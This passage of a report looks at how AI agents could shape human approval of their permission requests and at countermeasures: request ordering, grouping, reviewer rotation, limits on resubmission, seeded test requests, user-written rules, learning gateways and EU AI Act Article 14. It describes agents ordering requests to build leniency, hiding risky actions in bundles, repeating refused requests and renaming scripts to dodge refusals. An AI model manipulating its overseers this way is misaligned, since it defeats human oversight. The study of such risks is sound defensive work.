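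A queue can also limit how many requests the agent sends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If the system slows down, an agent that splits one job into thirty prompts mostly delays itself. Bringing in more reviewers would remove that delay, so it is the worst of the three responses if the company suspects approval shaping.

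### Changing the order

In the worked example, the agent does best by sending three small requests before seven large ones. The software could instead collect all ten and set the order itself.

| Order in which the overseer sees the requests | Expected approvals with three small requests | Expected approvals with none |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own order | 3.79 | 2.00 |
| Random order | 2.68 | 2.00 |
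| Large requests first | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Random order removes more than half of the gain but leaves some incentive, because some small requests will still come before large ones by chance. Showing the large requests first removes the incentive within the batch, but the small requests at the end of one batch could still make the overseer more lenient at the start of the next. The software also has to recognize which requests are large, and it can reorder only requests that don't depend on each other.

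### Grouping requests separately from the agent

An agent that groups its own requests can hide a risky action in a bundle or spread harmless work over many prompts. A separate process could group the requests instead, combining related harmless actions and giving each risky one its own prompt. The overseer would then give one easy approval, rather than thirty, for a set of thirty small, harmless commands.

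Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and the overseer reviews all the changes together. This works well for file edits, which the overseer can see in full and reject before they take effect, but less well for commands that act immediately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that existing products show the most information for file edits and whole plans, while most approval prompts show only the raw command on one line. Grouping these prompts would reduce the number of clicks but would not make any of the commands easier to judge.

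The software can also approve low-risk, reversible actions by a fixed rule, so that the agent has fewer easy requests it could use to get the overseer into the habit of approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes keeping human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact actions. The rule has to identify harmless actions correctly, because nobody will see the ones it approves.

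### Rotating reviewers

Rotating reviewers limits how much history an agent can build up with any one person. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends this for code review, so that no reviewer handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests.

At the rate of decline estimated from Anthropic's testers, a reviewer who starts by blocking 17% of dangerous commands blocks about 13% after ten prompts. Changing reviewers every ten prompts would keep the share blocked above about 13%, provided that each new reviewer also started at 17%.

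Code reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient toward most of them by similar amounts, so moving a reviewer from one agent to another may not reduce that leniency. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between different tasks, including versions of the same task with and without AI.

Rotating reviewers also takes time. If a new reviewer needs two minutes to understand a job and ten seconds for each prompt, changing reviewers every ten prompts more than doubles the total review time. The company also loses what the previous reviewer had learned about the project, and that knowledge matters most for the requests that are hardest to judge.

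### When a refused request comes back

An agent that can repeat a refused request needs the overseer to give in only once. If the overseer has a 30% chance of giving in to each repetition, the chance of approval within five repetitions is 83%. Under the simple rewards that Cursor describes for its autocomplete model, repeating a request has a positive expected reward whenever the overseer gives in more than a quarter of the time. If refusals carry no penalty, the expected reward is positive whenever there is any chance of approval.

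Partial reinforcement suggests that an overseer who sometimes approves a request after repeatedly refusing it may teach the agent to keep asking. In Capaldi's theory, animals learn to treat failure as a cue to respond. Similarly, an agent trained on sessions in which the third attempt worked could learn to continue after two refusals. The agent does not learn this during the session unless the company is updating it at the time, but each such approval that enters the training data can strengthen the pattern.

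A simple rule is that the agent can repeat a refused request only if it has new information. For example, it could ask again to delete a folder after a test shows that nothing uses the folder, but not just because it has found a more persuasive way to ask. The rule also helps the overseer, because refusing a request then ends the interruption as reliably as approving it.

If an agent may resubmit a refused request only when it has new information, the software has to apply that rule to what the action would do. Otherwise, the agent could rename a script and present it as a new request. The agent might still produce trivial facts to qualify, so a second reviewer could look at the original refusal alongside the new information and decide whether it changes anything.

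The overseer also needs a way to specify how much a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding any action that requires the password. An agent forbidden only to read the file may reasonably look for another way to proceed, but if every action requiring the password is forbidden, looking for another way amounts to repeating the refused request.

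If the overseer refuses a good request by mistake, the rule can delay the job, so the overseer should be able to reopen the request. Mistaken refusals should be uncommon where people refuse few permission prompts.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

These rules limit the agent's influence, but an overseer can still stop checking carefully when almost every request is harmless. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

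Professionals make the same mistake. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. As threats become rarer, people also answer "no threat" faster and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A company that looked only at speed and complaints about false alarms might think its reviewers were improving.

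Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which for an overseer would mean refusing harmless requests more often.

### Test requests that keep people alert

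Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such a burst of tests with tests scattered throughout the work. They had 102 students search 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in one display in ten. Each student did this once without tests and once with 50 extra displays that served as tests and were followed by feedback. About half of the students saw the extra displays in one block, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw them scattered among the real ones, and every extra display contained a T.

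Both methods improved the detection of real targets by similar amounts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, unlike in the earlier study. Students took longer to decide that a display contained no target, about 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. The tests added more time than these slower decisions did, because they increased the number of displays by a fifth and each came with three seconds of feedback.

In later experiments where people searched for two different targets, tests with one target did little to help them find the other. The benefit seemed to come from making a particular target feel more common, rather than from the feedback alone. If seeded checks are always requests to delete a database, they might therefore do little to help an overseer notice a script that leaks a password.

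The number of seeded tests needed is also a problem. Adding 50 to 250 real displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. If an agent's requests are almost never dangerous, reaching 25% would take one test for every three real requests. One test in every 50 requests would be enough to measure scrutiny in a large group, but it would raise the share to only about 2%.

Removing harmless requests from the overseer's queue may be an easier way to make dangerous ones less rare there. If two of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a fixed rule correctly approves 900 of the harmless ones, the overseer reviews the remaining 100, two of which are dangerous.

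Airports already use seeded checks on a large scale. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Airports have used the system mainly for training and monitoring, so its use does not show that it helps screeners find real weapons.

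Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The tests may still have helped, because a second reader may also help. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as mixed and note that a second reader may be too expensive.

Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when finding them earned more than finding common ones, although a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding reviewers for good oversight and dropping goals for the volume of work.

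### Prompts that look different or ask for a reason

If people approve prompts because they look familiar, changing how the prompts look might make people stop and read them. In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, people were less likely to accept a consent dialog when its design looked unfamiliar, but each person saw only one dialog, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect of a new design would last. The software, rather than the agent, should control the design, because otherwise the agent could learn which version people approve most easily.

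A prompt can also make the overseer think before answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" for important decisions. They also suggest having people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment. For example, an overseer could first write down which files a job should change and then compare that list with the request.

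Answering such questions at every prompt would take too long. If a written reason takes 20 seconds, requiring one for each of 150 prompts adds 50 minutes, while requiring one for only the ten riskiest adds just over three. Reviewers may also start typing "looks fine" each time. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance, so a company that chose its prompts by user satisfaction might remove the ones that reduced it.

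### Rules that users write in advance

An agent cannot weaken a rule that forbids an action outright, but Yan's August 2026 experiment suggests that people often won't write such rules. Each participant supervised the same simulated day using one of three permission systems. In one, they approved every action separately. In another, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

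| | Case by case | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Approval rate when the software asked about one | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan first assigned people at random across all three systems, then recruited more for the rules group alone. Rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval among the 94 people from the first stage (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), and 20.1 points less among all 113 (8.1 to 32.1).

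The rules were weak mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most decisions were therefore still made when the agent asked for approval, and people usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 and the other 15 went ahead automatically.

People who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts, which could explain part of the high approval rate but not all of it. Even if everyone who avoided a prompt would have refused, the rules group would have approved 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group. The rules group also received fewer prompts, so reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful. The experiment cannot show why the rules group approved more.

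People were often stricter in advance than in the moment. In 56 cases, the software asked participants in the rules group about an action to which they had said "never" before the task, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. The agent followed a script, so this change happened without any learned approval shaping. An agent that could learn would have even more reason to prefer "ask" to "never".

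Firm rules have a drawback too. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the task required. Private information was the exception, since a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach. People could not know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount of money, might be easier to commit to.

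### Gateways that learn from past approvals

Software could also write the rules by learning what the overseer usually approves. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and the overseer that estimates the probability p that the overseer would approve each action. The gateway allows the action if p is above an upper threshold, blocks it if p is below a lower one, and otherwise refers it to the overseer.

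The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar cases have similar answers. If the overseer approves writing a file to one folder, the gateway's confidence about writing to a similar folder increases. The estimate also gives recent answers more weight, because Ou expects people to become more permissive as they come to trust an agent.

Ou tested the gateway on simulated streams of 1,500 decisions. In the validation phase, it decided 68% of actions without asking the simulated overseer, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. Over the scored part of the simulation, it asked an average of 508 questions instead of 940.

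The gateway can't distinguish earned trust from approval shaping, so it could end up allowing dangerous commands. Suppose it allows any command with an estimated approval rate above 90%. Anthropic's testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in a session. A gateway that learned from the early answers would keep requesting approval for these commands, while one that learned from the late answers would allow them without requesting it. Giving more weight to recent answers would move the estimate toward the late rate.

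The approval would then become a standing permission. An overseer who was careless on Friday might be careful again on Monday, but the gateway would no longer request approval. Ou's simulation shows the same weakness. Once the gateway is confident about a type of action, it stops sending the overseer questions about it and can miss a later change in what the overseer would accept. With the same number of questions, choosing cases at random located the overseer's limits about as accurately as choosing only uncertain ones (78.4% against 76.5%).

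The simulation could not show whether an agent would exploit this, because the simulated overseer's trust did not depend on which requests the agent chose to make. An agent rewarded for getting its actions approved would have a strong incentive to do so, since a few approvals of similar harmless actions could get it permission for many later ones.

Asking again about a random sample of automatically allowed actions would reveal some of these mistakes, especially if the questions went to a different reviewer. Permissions could also expire after a few weeks. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, software could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This makes the new permission visible, but a user who has learned to approve the agent's requests may approve the rule too.

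### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it does not limit the number of prompts or explicitly require seeded checks, rotation or random order. The closest it comes to a rule about reviewers is for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

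Knowing about automation bias may not protect an overseer much, since Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. The company that uses the system controls much of that context, such as workload and deadlines.

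Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered through EU product law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it asks for permission, so many of the agents discussed here may never fall under Article 14.
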